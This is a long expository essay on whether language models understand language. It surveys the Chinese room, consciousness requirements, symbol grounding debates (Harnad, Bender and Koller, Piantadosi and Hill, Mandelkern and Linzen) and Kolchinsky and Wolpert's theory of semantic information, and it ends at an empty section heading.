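Kim, more cautiously, argues only that the room has lost much of its intuitive force. The picture of a man with a rulebook assumes that someone wrote the rules in advance, that the symbols are related only as the rules state, and that the system has no access to what it is processing. These assumptions suited the AI of 1980. Since then, researchers have found that networks trained on images and networks trained on text develop similar internal structure, although a 2026 reanalysis that Kim cites found much less overall similarity after correcting for network size. In an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a researcher inserted a concept into a model's internal state, and the best model named it about 20% of the time. Kim doesn't take any of this as proof of understanding.

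Searle said that nothing in his argument depended on the details of Schank's programs, so it doesn't need the simple rulebook that Kim describes. Such a rulebook could hardly work anyway. Shieber's calculations rule out a memorising machine of any feasible size, so rules that could handle open-ended conversation would have to capture a great deal about how the world is organised. If someone printed out a model's weights and handed them to the man in the room, the room would have all the internal structure that Kim finds in the model, and the man would still not understand Chinese. Kim accepts that the formal argument may survive, and the criticism works better against people who have in mind only the image of a man following a rulebook.

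Loginov and colleagues offer an updated version of Searle's room, the Chinese Token-Training Room. A person sees sequences of Chinese tokens, guesses the next one, and is then told only what it actually was. After an enormous number of rounds, the person can write fluent Chinese without ever having seen what any of it refers to. A sceptic would say that this person has learned to predict Chinese but not to understand it. Wright uses almost the same story to argue the opposite, that a network that starts without a rulebook has to develop something like understanding to improve. Nobody has had this training, so neither intuition is strong evidence. Loginov and colleagues think that the sceptic faces the same choice as Searle. A room limited to predicting tokens probably couldn't sustain unrestricted conversation, and if enough were added for it to do so, it would no longer so obviously lack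 understanding.

Borg separates the question of whether a language model's sentences have meaning from the question of whether the model understands them, which the Chinese room argument treats as one. As Kim reports, Borg argues in *LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms* (2025) that the sentences do have meaning, because the model defers to an existing practice in which people use those words. On this view, "tiger" in the model's output means tiger for much the same reason as when a person uses the word. But the model may lack original intentionality, meaning that doesn't depend on anyone else's, and Borg tentatively suggests that it may then make no sense to say that the model understands. A tester can therefore accept that a model's answers mean what they appear to mean without accepting that the model understands them.

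### Does understanding require consciousness?

There is some doubt about whether Searle's Chinese room argument was about consciousness. Wright says the 1980 paper doesn't mention consciousness, but in 2010 Searle described the argument as showing that programs are not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". Loginov and colleagues think he was concerned with consciously grasping a meaning, because he held that unconscious mental states make sense only as states that could become conscious. If they are right, the argument leads to a further requirement, that a system must have experiences to understand.

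Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, defends a version of this requirement. He distinguishes a physical pattern from its meaning. The same ink can look like a vase or two faces, so the meaning is not in the ink, and he concludes that only a mind can turn patterns into meanings. A system can connect its symbols to other symbols, or to cameras and motors, but he argues that this doesn't explain why the symbols should mean anything *to* the system. No description conveys the taste of an apple to someone who has never eaten one. Masi concludes that intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on an outside interpreter, "plausibly requires phenomenal consciousness", that is, subjective experience.

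The vase example shows that meaning depends on an interpreter, but not that the interpreter must be conscious. A program could also switch between two readings of the picture and answer questions about whichever it was using. Masi would call this operational competence, which he distinguishes from understanding. He also lists many mistakes that language models make, such as doing worse on a maths problem when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. He concedes that these failures do not prove that models lack consciousness or intrinsic meaning, so his argument has to rest on the connection between meaning and experience.

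In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi deny that connection. They distinguish the structure of meaning from conscious access to it. The mathematical definition of a group, a kind of algebraic structure, had consequences that nobody had thought of when it was introduced, so its meaning went beyond anyone's experience of it. They argue that a system understands if it is sensitive to such structure, for example if it can translate an unpublished poem in a way that fits the whole. They agree with Searle that his original room understands nothing, but their reason is that its primitive rulebook contains no model of what the language means.

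The mathematical example is not enough to show understanding, because a textbook also contains truths about groups that its readers haven't noticed, and it doesn't understand them. The case for machine understanding therefore depends on the sensitivity, which testers can investigate, and on the claim that experience would add nothing essential. They support that claim with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, they say, she gains a new way of accessing what she already understood but no new layer of meaning. Yet they concede in a footnote that her first experience of colour already gives her "a certain meaningful content". Masi could accept that and ask where the content came from, if not from the experience.

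Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough for understanding meaning. In his thought experiment, a fully conscious copyist tries hard to reproduce hieroglyphs correctly without knowing what any of them mean. The copy may be accurate or inaccurate, but the copyist has not made a claim that could be true or false. Krzanowski thinks that language models also lack a commitment to truth, and that becoming conscious would not by itself give them one.

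This is compatible with Masi's view, since something can be necessary without being sufficient. Searle's room supports Krzanowski, because the man inside is conscious throughout. Kim takes the thought experiment to show that experience alone does not produce understanding in a system that captures nothing about the world and cannot monitor itself.

Benchmarks cannot settle whether understanding requires consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine a chatbot that excels on every possible benchmark, apparently without any subjective experience. People who agree on all those facts can still disagree about whether it understands, because their definitions of understanding give consciousness different roles. Human cases are a little more informative. Kim mentions people with blindsight, who can distinguish visual stimuli they aren't aware of seeing, and skilled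 chess players who grasp a position without being able to explain how. These cases show that much useful processing can happen without awareness or explanation. Masi could reply that these people are still conscious, so the cases don't show that a system with no experience could understand.

Whether a particular machine is conscious is a different question, and how it is built is relevant evidence. Loginov and colleagues suggest comparing its architecture with what theories of consciousness require. They give its behaviour less weight than an animal's, because animals share our biology and AI systems may be unusually good at producing the right output without the underlying ability. But the theories disagree, and Wright thinks we may never know whether an AI has experiences. A tester who requires consciousness at step 3 would so have to leave the verdict open for current language models,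 even if they passed every other test.

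## Whether words must be connected to things

The robot reply to Searle assumes that a program needs causal connections to the world before its symbols can mean anything. A language model trained only on text has no camera or hands. If the assumption is right, a tester could reject the claim that such a model understands a word like "apple" without asking it any questions. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about. People disagree about whether words need grounding and whether text could supply it.

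### Harnad's dictionary and his robot

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word leads only to more Chinese characters, and looking those up leads to still more. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he compared that person's position to that of a system that has only symbols.

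Any dictionary that defines all its words with its own words must contain circular definitions, such as "large" defined as "big" and "big" as "large". But if you already know "big", you can learn "large" from its definition, so only some words have to get their meaning in another way. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many such words there are and how they differ from the rest.

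Harnad proposed that these basic words get their meaning through perception. A child learns to recognise horses and stripes by sight, and can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The child could identify a zebra on first seeing one, so "zebra" is grounded through "horse" and "stripes". On Harnad's theory, people can therefore understand words for things they have never seen, provided the chain of definitions ends in words for things they can recognise. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning to recognise such things. Unlike Searle, he was hopeful that an artificial system could solve the problem.

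The Turing test doesn't check for this ability, because the judge and the machine exchange only text. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, calls it the pen-pal test, or T2, and points out that a real pen pal could open an envelope with a blue object inside and comment on it. He preferred a robotic test, T3, in which a robot must converse and deal with people and objects as a person does, for a lifetime if necessary. He didn't think the robot also had to match a human brain internally.

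Many chatbots now accept images and can comment on a photograph of the blue object. That is a small part of T3, and no robot comes close to passing the whole test. A tester can still apply the idea on a smaller scale by checking whether a system can tell apart, name and describe the things its words stand for. Harnad thought that a system that could do this for all its words would have meanings of its own, although he granted that it might still lack subjective meaning.

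### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller turned Harnad's problem into an argument about language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with an intent that it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. If someone says "Open the window!", the listener must work out that the speaker wants a particular window open, and that window is not part of language.

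A listener works out what a speaker intends partly from the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it. Bender and Koller treat this as a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, between expressions (E) and their conventional meanings (S). They assume that conventional meanings also connect to something outside language, for example because people can check whether a sentence is true of the world.

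In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

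At first A notices nothing, because much of their conversation is small talk and O only has to produce something that fits. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" stands for, so it can't build one. It has noticed that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes a person with something to say wrote it, much as ELIZA's users did. Finally, a bear chases A. She asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and O has no useful answer.

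Bender and Koller conclude that O never learned what A and B meant. The messages depend on what A and B wanted to say and on how English expresses those intents, but O gets only the messages. More messages wouldn't help, because O would still have no access to the intents or the objects.

Bender and Koller give two simpler examples of what is missing. In the first, a model trained on Java programs, without ever seeing what any of them does, is asked to run one. In the second, a model trained on large amounts of text and many photographs, with no link between the two, is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and say this is their point. A system that knows what Java programs mean can run them, but the training data don't contain what the model would need to learn how.

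The story contains two claims, that O doesn't learn meaning and that people would eventually find O out. One could be true without the other, and the second looks weaker now than it did in 2020. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", while a current chatbot will offer practical advice about bears and sticks. The comparison is not quite fair, because the octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a chatbot has learned from many descriptions of bears. But Bender and Koller wrote that the amount of text made no difference to their argument.

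Some translation programs learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translated sentences. Bender and Koller said that if these programs became as accurate as programs trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because they allow that interpretation, it is hard to see what a text-only system could do to refute their first claim, which depends mostly on their definition of meaning.

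The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they accept that photographs or records of successful conversations could teach a system something about meaning. Most chatbots are also trained on rankings of which replies better served what someone wanted, and these rankings arguably carry some information about communicative intent. Plain text can also contain more than form. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that Java code on the internet includes tests that specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

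*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Those who disagree with Bender and Koller have made three main replies.

### Meaning as relations among internal states

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that the octopus story assumes what it needs to prove, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it, and you can understand "aphid-sized accordion" even if no such thing exists. Their best example is "postage stamp". Stamps are usually small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of glass or sell them entirely online. You would recognise these as stamps even if you had never thought of them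 before, so the word can't get its meaning from a list of the stamps you have come across.

On their view, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in its links with other concepts. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When people began paying with credit cards, they immediately knew they could buy stamps with them, because the change in one concept carried over to the other. Philosophers call this a conceptual-role or inferential-role account of meaning. If this account is right, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it grasps the word, since knowing that it learned from text isn't enough to decide.

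Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced the movements. In answer to the point about intentions, they argue that if a model's words come from an internal state with the right conceptual role, the model intends them at least in the sense of having something to express. They think large models probably also do some implicit planning, though less than people do.

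The standard objection is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which a planet is exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but another substance, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from "there is water in the glass". But "water" referred to H₂O here and XYZ there, even though the relations among people's concepts were the same. Those relations alone therefore can't fix what a word refers to.

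Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. People who didn't know that water was H₂O still meant something by "water". Similarly, the octopus knows some of what "coconut" means but not what a coconut looks like. Relations between concepts may be all a system needs to know that coconuts grow on trees, but they won't be enough if it has to hand over a coconut.

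Knowing how words relate to each other can also bring a system close to connecting them to things. Suppose you know all the distances between the towns on an island but have no map. You can draw one that is correct except that it may be rotated or a mirror image, and once someone gives you the true positions of three towns that don't lie on a straight line, you can work out the rest. Piantadosi and Hill cite a similar result from a 2021 experiment by Patel and Pavlick. After a few examples that linked words to a grounded domain, language models could line up the rest of their structure with it. Another team found that a model trained on text had recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which. Neither result shows that the words referred to anything before someone supplied the examples, but they suggest that the difference between a text-trained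 model and a grounded one may be small.

### Reference through the history of a word

The second reply accepts that meaning needs reference, but denies that speakers must have encountered what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, a student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which states falsely that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this claim to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, and everything Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel better. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

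Philosophers who follow Saul Kripke and Putnam explain this by the history of the word. People gave Peano a name, others picked it up from them, and the chain eventually reached whoever wrote the sentence Luke read. A speaker doesn't have to know this history or be able to recognise Peano. Similarly, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they say "beech" they are talking about beeches because they defer to people who can. This view is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

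Suppose ants happen to trace the same sentence about Peano in the sand. Their marks don't refer to anyone, because no chain of use connects them to him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model is more like Luke or more like the ants. Its training text consists of words that people used to talk about things, so the chain reaches the model's input, whether or not the model can follow it back. If the model counts as a member of our linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano even when it gets the facts about him wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it is a member.

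They support the idea with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact is through a text screen. If he learned to use it and wrote about Peano, most people would say he was referring to Peano. This is good evidence that a speaker doesn't need to perceive things to refer to them. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a person and we naturally assume he is trying to talk to somebody.

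That assumption is the basis of the main objection. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Kripke's own account requires a deferential intention, meaning that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for whatever the others were using it for. Luke does this without thinking, and the ants don't do it at all. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some such requirement is plausible, but warn against setting a stricter one for models than for children, who use names successfully before they have any idea of a linguistic community. They say it is an open question whether a model can have even this minimal intention.

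New names are a further problem. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald consider the view that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written without having thoughts of their own. They argue that even a new sentence from a model can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. But suppose a chatbot searching a company's records notices a group of faulty orders that nobody had spotted, and starts calling it "the Marlow batch". The name seems to refer to those orders, though nobody had used it for them before.

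Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such cases would make sense if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, so that it could introduce a name as a person does. One could avoid attributing these to the model by saying that the name refers only once the company's staff start using it. Or the name could get its reference from the description "this group of orders", whose words do have a history. This last answer seems to work for the example, but the history of the words isn't enough to make the description pick out the right orders. The model also has to respond to the records in the right way.

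Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Luke's one false belief is enough for him to refer to Peano, but nobody would say he understands much about Peano. If reference is so easy, showing that a model's words refer does little to show that the model understands them.

### Content from what training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply Harnad's question to the lists of numbers inside a neural network. They distinguish five things that people have called grounding:

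- Referential: an internal state is connected to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor: a concept draws on perception and movement.
- Relational: a word has connections with other words.
- Communicative: speakers share enough to understand one another.
- Epistemic: a system has links to a source of knowledge, such as a database.

They argue that referential grounding is the kind that matters for deciding whether a model's states have meaning of their own. Looking things up in an encyclopedia gives a chatbot a source of knowledge, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot's internal state for "Peano" is about Peano.

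They draw on an answer that ties a state's content to its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. Similarly, if a state inside an animal carries information about predators, and carrying such information helped the animal's ancestors survive, then the state's function is to indicate predators. On this account, having that function makes the state about predators. Training can do the same job as natural selection, because it keeps the settings that improve the network's results.

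For a network trained only to predict text, the most obvious function of its states is to carry information about text. Training on human feedback changes what counts as a good result. If raters prefer correct replies, training can preserve a state because it carries information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that some models trained on text and then on feedback meet the requirement. Adding a camera or a body is neither necessary nor enough. A system trained to match pictures with captions might only have states whose function is to match files.

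This reply faces a difficulty because raters can reward only what seems correct to them. If every rater believes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, training will favour that false answer. The function of the model's states may then be to indicate what raters will approve of rather than what is true. The biological version of the account has a similar problem. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies, and it is hard to say whether the state that triggers the snap is about flies or about small dark things.

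The account has a partial answer to this objection. Raters' beliefs about everyday matters are usually true for good reason, and developers also train models on tasks where success doesn't depend on raters' opinions, such as writing code that has to run. But the case for grounding then varies by subject, and is stronger for Java than for the taste of coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming that language models understand anything. They think grounded states may be an important step towards understanding, but are probably not enough for it.

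### A town known only from text

The replies have different implications for the following case. Suppose a model trained only on text writes that Whitby, a town on the Yorkshire coast, has a ruined abbey above its harbour. Now suppose a fault fills another computer's memory with random numbers that happen to match the model's parameters exactly. This duplicate writes the same sentence, but nobody trained it, and no text about Whitby influenced its parameters.

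| Account | The trained model | The chance duplicate | What a tester has to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | "Whitby" is not grounded if the model can't connect any of its words with things | Same as the trained model | Whether the system can recognise what its words name |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Meaningful, as far as the relations among its states are right | Same as the trained model | How the system's internal states are related |
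| Mandelkern and Linzen | Refers to Whitby, if the model belongs to our linguistic community | Doesn't refer to Whitby | Where the system got its words |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | About Whitby, if training selected states for carrying information about the town | Not about Whitby | What the system's training rewarded |

The two historical accounts distinguish between machines that neither behavioural tests nor inspection of their parameters could tell apart, since the parameters are the same in both. Anyone who adopts one of these accounts at step 3 adds what Chen and colleagues call an etiology requirement, and needs the training records to apply it.

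Many people would say that if two machines are identical, whatever one understands, the other does too. That intuition supports Piantadosi and Hill. But the ants' sentence also looks exactly like Luke's, and there the difference seems obviously due to history. One way to keep both intuitions is to say that history determines what a word refers to, while understanding depends more on what the system can do with the word. The duplicate could then be as competent as the original without being connected to the real Whitby.

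On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the duplicate could soon become connected to things. If a visitor types "Tell me about Whitby", the duplicate receives a name whose history of use connects it to the town, just as Luke received "Peano" in a single sentence. The duplicate could then use the name to refer to the town, provided that it can join a linguistic community at all. On the selection account, a visitor's message is presumably not enough, since no process has yet selected the duplicate's states for anything.

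The accounts also disagree about a model with mistaken beliefs. Suppose that most of what the trained model has read about Whitby is true of Scarborough, further down the coast. If the model's concept were about whichever town best fits the model's description, it would be about Scarborough. On the historical account, the model's word "Whitby" still refers to Whitby, and the model is badly wrong about the town. People usually treat confused speakers in the second way, which is why a tester can mark the model's answers about Whitby as false rather than true of Scarborough.

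### What text leaves out

How much a model can learn about things from text alone is an empirical question, and it bears most directly on Piantadosi and Hill's account. Bender and Koller mention that gaps can be expected because the distribution of words doesn't match the distribution of things. People seldom write "four-legged dog", because everybody knows that dogs have four legs. Writers may therefore most often leave out the facts that are most obvious to anyone who can see and touch things.

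Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared language models with people on about 4,442 words, using human ratings from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms (829 participants) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 participants). Some ratings were sensory, such as how far people experience the thing by smell or touch. Others were motor, such as how far it involves an action of the hand or foot, or were unrelated to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant the word's meaning is. Some of the models had been trained on images as well as text.

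The models' ratings matched people's most closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on motor ones. Models trained with images were closer to people on features related to vision. Piantadosi and Hill had already cited studies in which models trained on several kinds of input matched human judgements better than text-only models did. The results fit their view that meaning comes in degrees and that extra senses enrich it, as well as Harnad's expectation that words for perceptible things depend on perception.

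The results don't settle which account is right, because ratings don't test reference. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, "rose" in a model's output could refer to roses even if the model judged their smell badly. The ratings are also verbal answers about human experience, and a person born without a sense of smell might give unusual answers about roses but would still know what a rose is. Finally, commercial models that process images can differ from text-only ones in size and training data, so the images may not explain all of the better match on visual features.

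The study does give testers a reason to treat different claims of understanding differently. A model might correctly identify the agent and patient in "The lawyer kicked the author" with little grasp of what kicking is like. Claiming that a text-trained model understands "kick" itself is riskier, because Xu and colleagues found the least agreement on motor features. If the claim includes recognising a kick, the tester should show the system videos, and a model that accepts only text cannot take that part of the test.

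## Whether meaning requires energy use and self-maintenance

Some researchers think that information means something to a system only if the system's continued existence depends on that information. A bird that is wrong about where it hid its food may starve, whereas the computer running a language model keeps running when the model gets Whitby's history wrong. A model could have every causal link to Whitby that Mandelkern and Linzen ask for and still not meet this condition.

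The most fully worked-out version comes from Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They start from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study telecommunications, and which measures how strongly two things are correlated, regardless of what the correlation means. They call this correlation syntactic information, though it has nothing to do with grammar. They define semantic information as the part of a system's syntactic information that is "causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence".

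The definition does not depend on a system's history, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a theory that also covers things natural selection never shaped, such as synthetic organisms. The trained model and its chance duplicate would therefore get the same score in the same surroundings, whereas on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account they would differ.

### Scrambling what a system knows

To find out whether a system needs the information it has about its surroundings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine scrambling that information. If you swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble into dust over the next year. If you move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, they are about as likely to still exist an hour later. But if you move birds that have hidden food to random parts of the forest, they can't find it, and more of them die within the year. Using energy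 is therefore not enough to make a system depend on such information. Heat flowing from the sea into the air drives a hurricane, but being correlated with its particular surroundings does little to help it last.

In the formal version, the world consists of a system X and an environment Y. A joint probability distribution p(x₀, y₀) gives the probability of each combination of their states at the start, and both then change over time until a chosen moment τ. A viability function V measures how far the system still exists at that moment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's states:

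V = −S(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

Entropy, S, is zero if the system is certain to be in one state, and grows as the probability spreads over more states. A system equally likely to be in any of eight states has an entropy of 3 bits, so its viability, −S, is −3 bits.

Low entropy matters because very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to one. Suppose a much simpler system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and can maintain itself in only 2¹⁰ of them. If its entropy rises to 90 bits, the chance that it is still in one of those states is at most about (100 − 90)/(100 − 10), or 11%. But a system can also have low entropy and be in a state in which it can't maintain itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the measure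 might not change if one turned into the other. They also allow other viability functions, such as the probability that the system can still maintain itself.

The correlation between system and environment at the start is their mutual information:

I(X₀; Y₀) = Σ p(x₀, y₀) log₂ [p(x₀, y₀) / (p(x₀) p(y₀))]

Full scrambling replaces p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀)p(y₀). Each state of the system is as likely as before, and so is each state of the environment, but neither now tells you anything about the other. The system then follows the same rules as before, and the value of the information is the viability it loses:

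ΔV = V(actual) − V(fully scrambled)

This doesn't tell us which bits made the difference, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling. They group some states of the environment together and remove the system's information about differences within each group. Among all the groupings that leave viability unchanged, they choose the one that preserves the least mutual information. The number of bits left is the amount of semantic information:

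Amount = the smallest I(X₀; Y₀) for which V(partly scrambled) = V(actual)

Dividing this by the original mutual information gives the system's semantic efficiency, which lies between 0 and 1.

### An agent with two bits

A toy case is easier to follow if viability is the probability of survival instead of negative entropy. An agent stands between two boxes. Food is in one of them, with equal probability for each. The agent has time to open only one box, and it dies if that box is empty. A lamp overhead is equally likely to be red or green, regardless of where the food is. The agent's memory correctly records the food's location and the lamp's colour, and the agent always opens the box where it remembers the food being.

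Each of the four combinations has a probability of ¼, and the memory always matches the world, so the mutual information is log₂[¼ / (¼ × ¼)], or 2 bits.

| Information scrambled | Bits left | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| Lamp colour | 1 | 100% |
| Food location | 1 | 50% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

Scrambling the agent's information about the food's location halves its chance of survival, but scrambling its information about the colour has no effect. Only 1 of its 2 bits is therefore semantic information, so its semantic efficiency is 0.5. Together, the two bits raise its chance of survival by 50 percentage points.

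The method also assigns content to the agent's memory states. Once the colour bit is gone, the state "left, red" indicates that the food is on the left but carries no information about the lamp. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the remaining information about the environment as the state's semantic content.

An agent that always opened the other box would certainly die, and scrambling its memory would raise its chance of survival to 50%. The value of its information would be minus 50 percentage points, although the amount of semantic information would still be 1 bit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert think this is how their theory allows a system to misrepresent the world.

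They also ran a small simulation that measured viability as negative entropy. Food is in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. That amounts to log₂5, or 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places, and only 1.37 of the bits are semantic. Scrambling all the information lowers viability by 22.1 bits, largely because the model assigns death an entropy of 100 bits to reflect that there are many more ways to be dead than alive.

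In the theory, acquiring information uses energy. Any process that lowers a system's entropy by one bit must release at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with a hamburger that contains a million joules and could be in either of two places. An agent that has time to visit only one place and doesn't know which to choose loses half a million joules on average. One bit of information can therefore gain an agent vastly more energy than the minimum needed to acquire it.

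### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a simulated animal looking for food. The forager moves in a straight line until food comes within range of its sensor, then turns towards it. The sensor's range, R, is four times the distance, r, from which the forager can collect food. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate, each item of food refills a tenth of its tank, and it dies when the tank is empty. The viability function is the forager's expected lifetime.

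The forager gains information as it moves. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this observed semantic information, to distinguish it from information stored at the start. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled this information by adding noise to the sensor. At noise level η, the forager sets off in a random direction up to 180η degrees to either side of the food, and each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits. This is zero at η = 1, when the direction is completely random, and grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, because an exact direction has infinitely many decimal places.

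They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a critical level, given by

sin(πη_c) = r/R

With r/R = ¼, the forager can be up to 14.5 degrees off and still pass close enough to collect the food. This corresponds to η_c ≈ 0.08, or about 3.6 bits per detection. With less information, it sometimes misses, and its life expectancy falls steeply. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold. The threshold depends on the forager's geometry but not on its speed or how fast it burns fuel. It was the same in simulations of three other ways of searching.

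Foragers with useless sensors still ran into some food. In one set of simulations, they started with half a tank, and the formula for their expected lifetime gives about 83% of the time a full tank would last without eating. At two and a half times the speed, they would find food as fast as they used it up and hardly ever starve. The sensor would then carry almost no semantic information, however well it worked.

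The study shows that researchers can calculate semantic information in a model with many parts. It is weak evidence that meaning consists in what a system needs to survive, because the model's rules already made survival depend on finding food. Gourab Ghoshal, one of the researchers, said in a University of Rochester article that the big question was whether the approach would apply to more complex models.

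Since then, *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) has applied the theory to a computer model of a bacterium that moves in response to chemicals, and *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) has applied it to a model of all the life on a planet. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) report similar thresholds in the planetary model and discuss laboratory experiments that could investigate the theory. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* considers synthetic cells, including ones that are not alive, a suitable subject.

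### Energy and life as conditions for thought

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that processing information in the real world takes energy, which depends on the material doing the processing. He concludes that we can't assume thinking would be the same in any material, or use that assumption to support claims that artificial intelligence is feasible or that people could transfer their minds into computers.

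A functionalist can agree that a brain made of water pipes would need far too much energy to be practical, because that has little bearing on whether the pipes would understand anything if someone built them. Similarly, giving a computer a more efficient power supply doesn't change its answers. For energy use to matter to understanding, it would have to affect processing in a way that understanding requires. Metabolic limits on how neurons encode information might do this. In *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of its substrate?"), Poczobut quotes Thagard as allowing that some simulations might become conscious, but finding it equally plausible that they won't, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet".

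Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, gives energy a different role. A physical agent can't store or process every detail of what it observes, so it has to group observations that have the same causal consequences. Li treats these groups as meanings and argues that limited energy forces them into a discrete form resembling language. The proposed limit on processing in a time Δt is roughly

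B ≈ P_max Δt / (k_BT ln 2)

where P_max is the agent's maximum power. For a 20-watt device at body temperature, this comes to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which seems much too generous to force anything into words. Limits on memory and practical computing speed are likelier causes. Li's account also has no survival condition, so it wouldn't exclude a language model for having nothing to lose.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational. They connect the ability to pick out what is relevant with autopoiesis (an organism's continual production of itself), anticipation and adaptation. The foraging model illustrates part of the problem, because its programmers decided in advance what counted as food and the forager never had to discover that it should look for food. But a language model can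 find the one sentence in a long report that answers a question without maintaining a body. This is one form of picking out what is relevant, so anyone making this argument has to show that understanding needs the biological form too.

Other researchers want to give machines something to maintain. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that robots should have vulnerable bodies and regulate their own internal conditions. In people, this regulation, called homeostasis, keeps body temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. Kadambi and colleagues made a similar proposal in *Neuron* in 2026. It matters whether the machine really has anything to lose. A programmer can store a number called "energy" and instruct a chatbot to keep it above zero, but if nothing happens when it reaches zero, the number is just more text for the chatbot to process.

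### Importance and content

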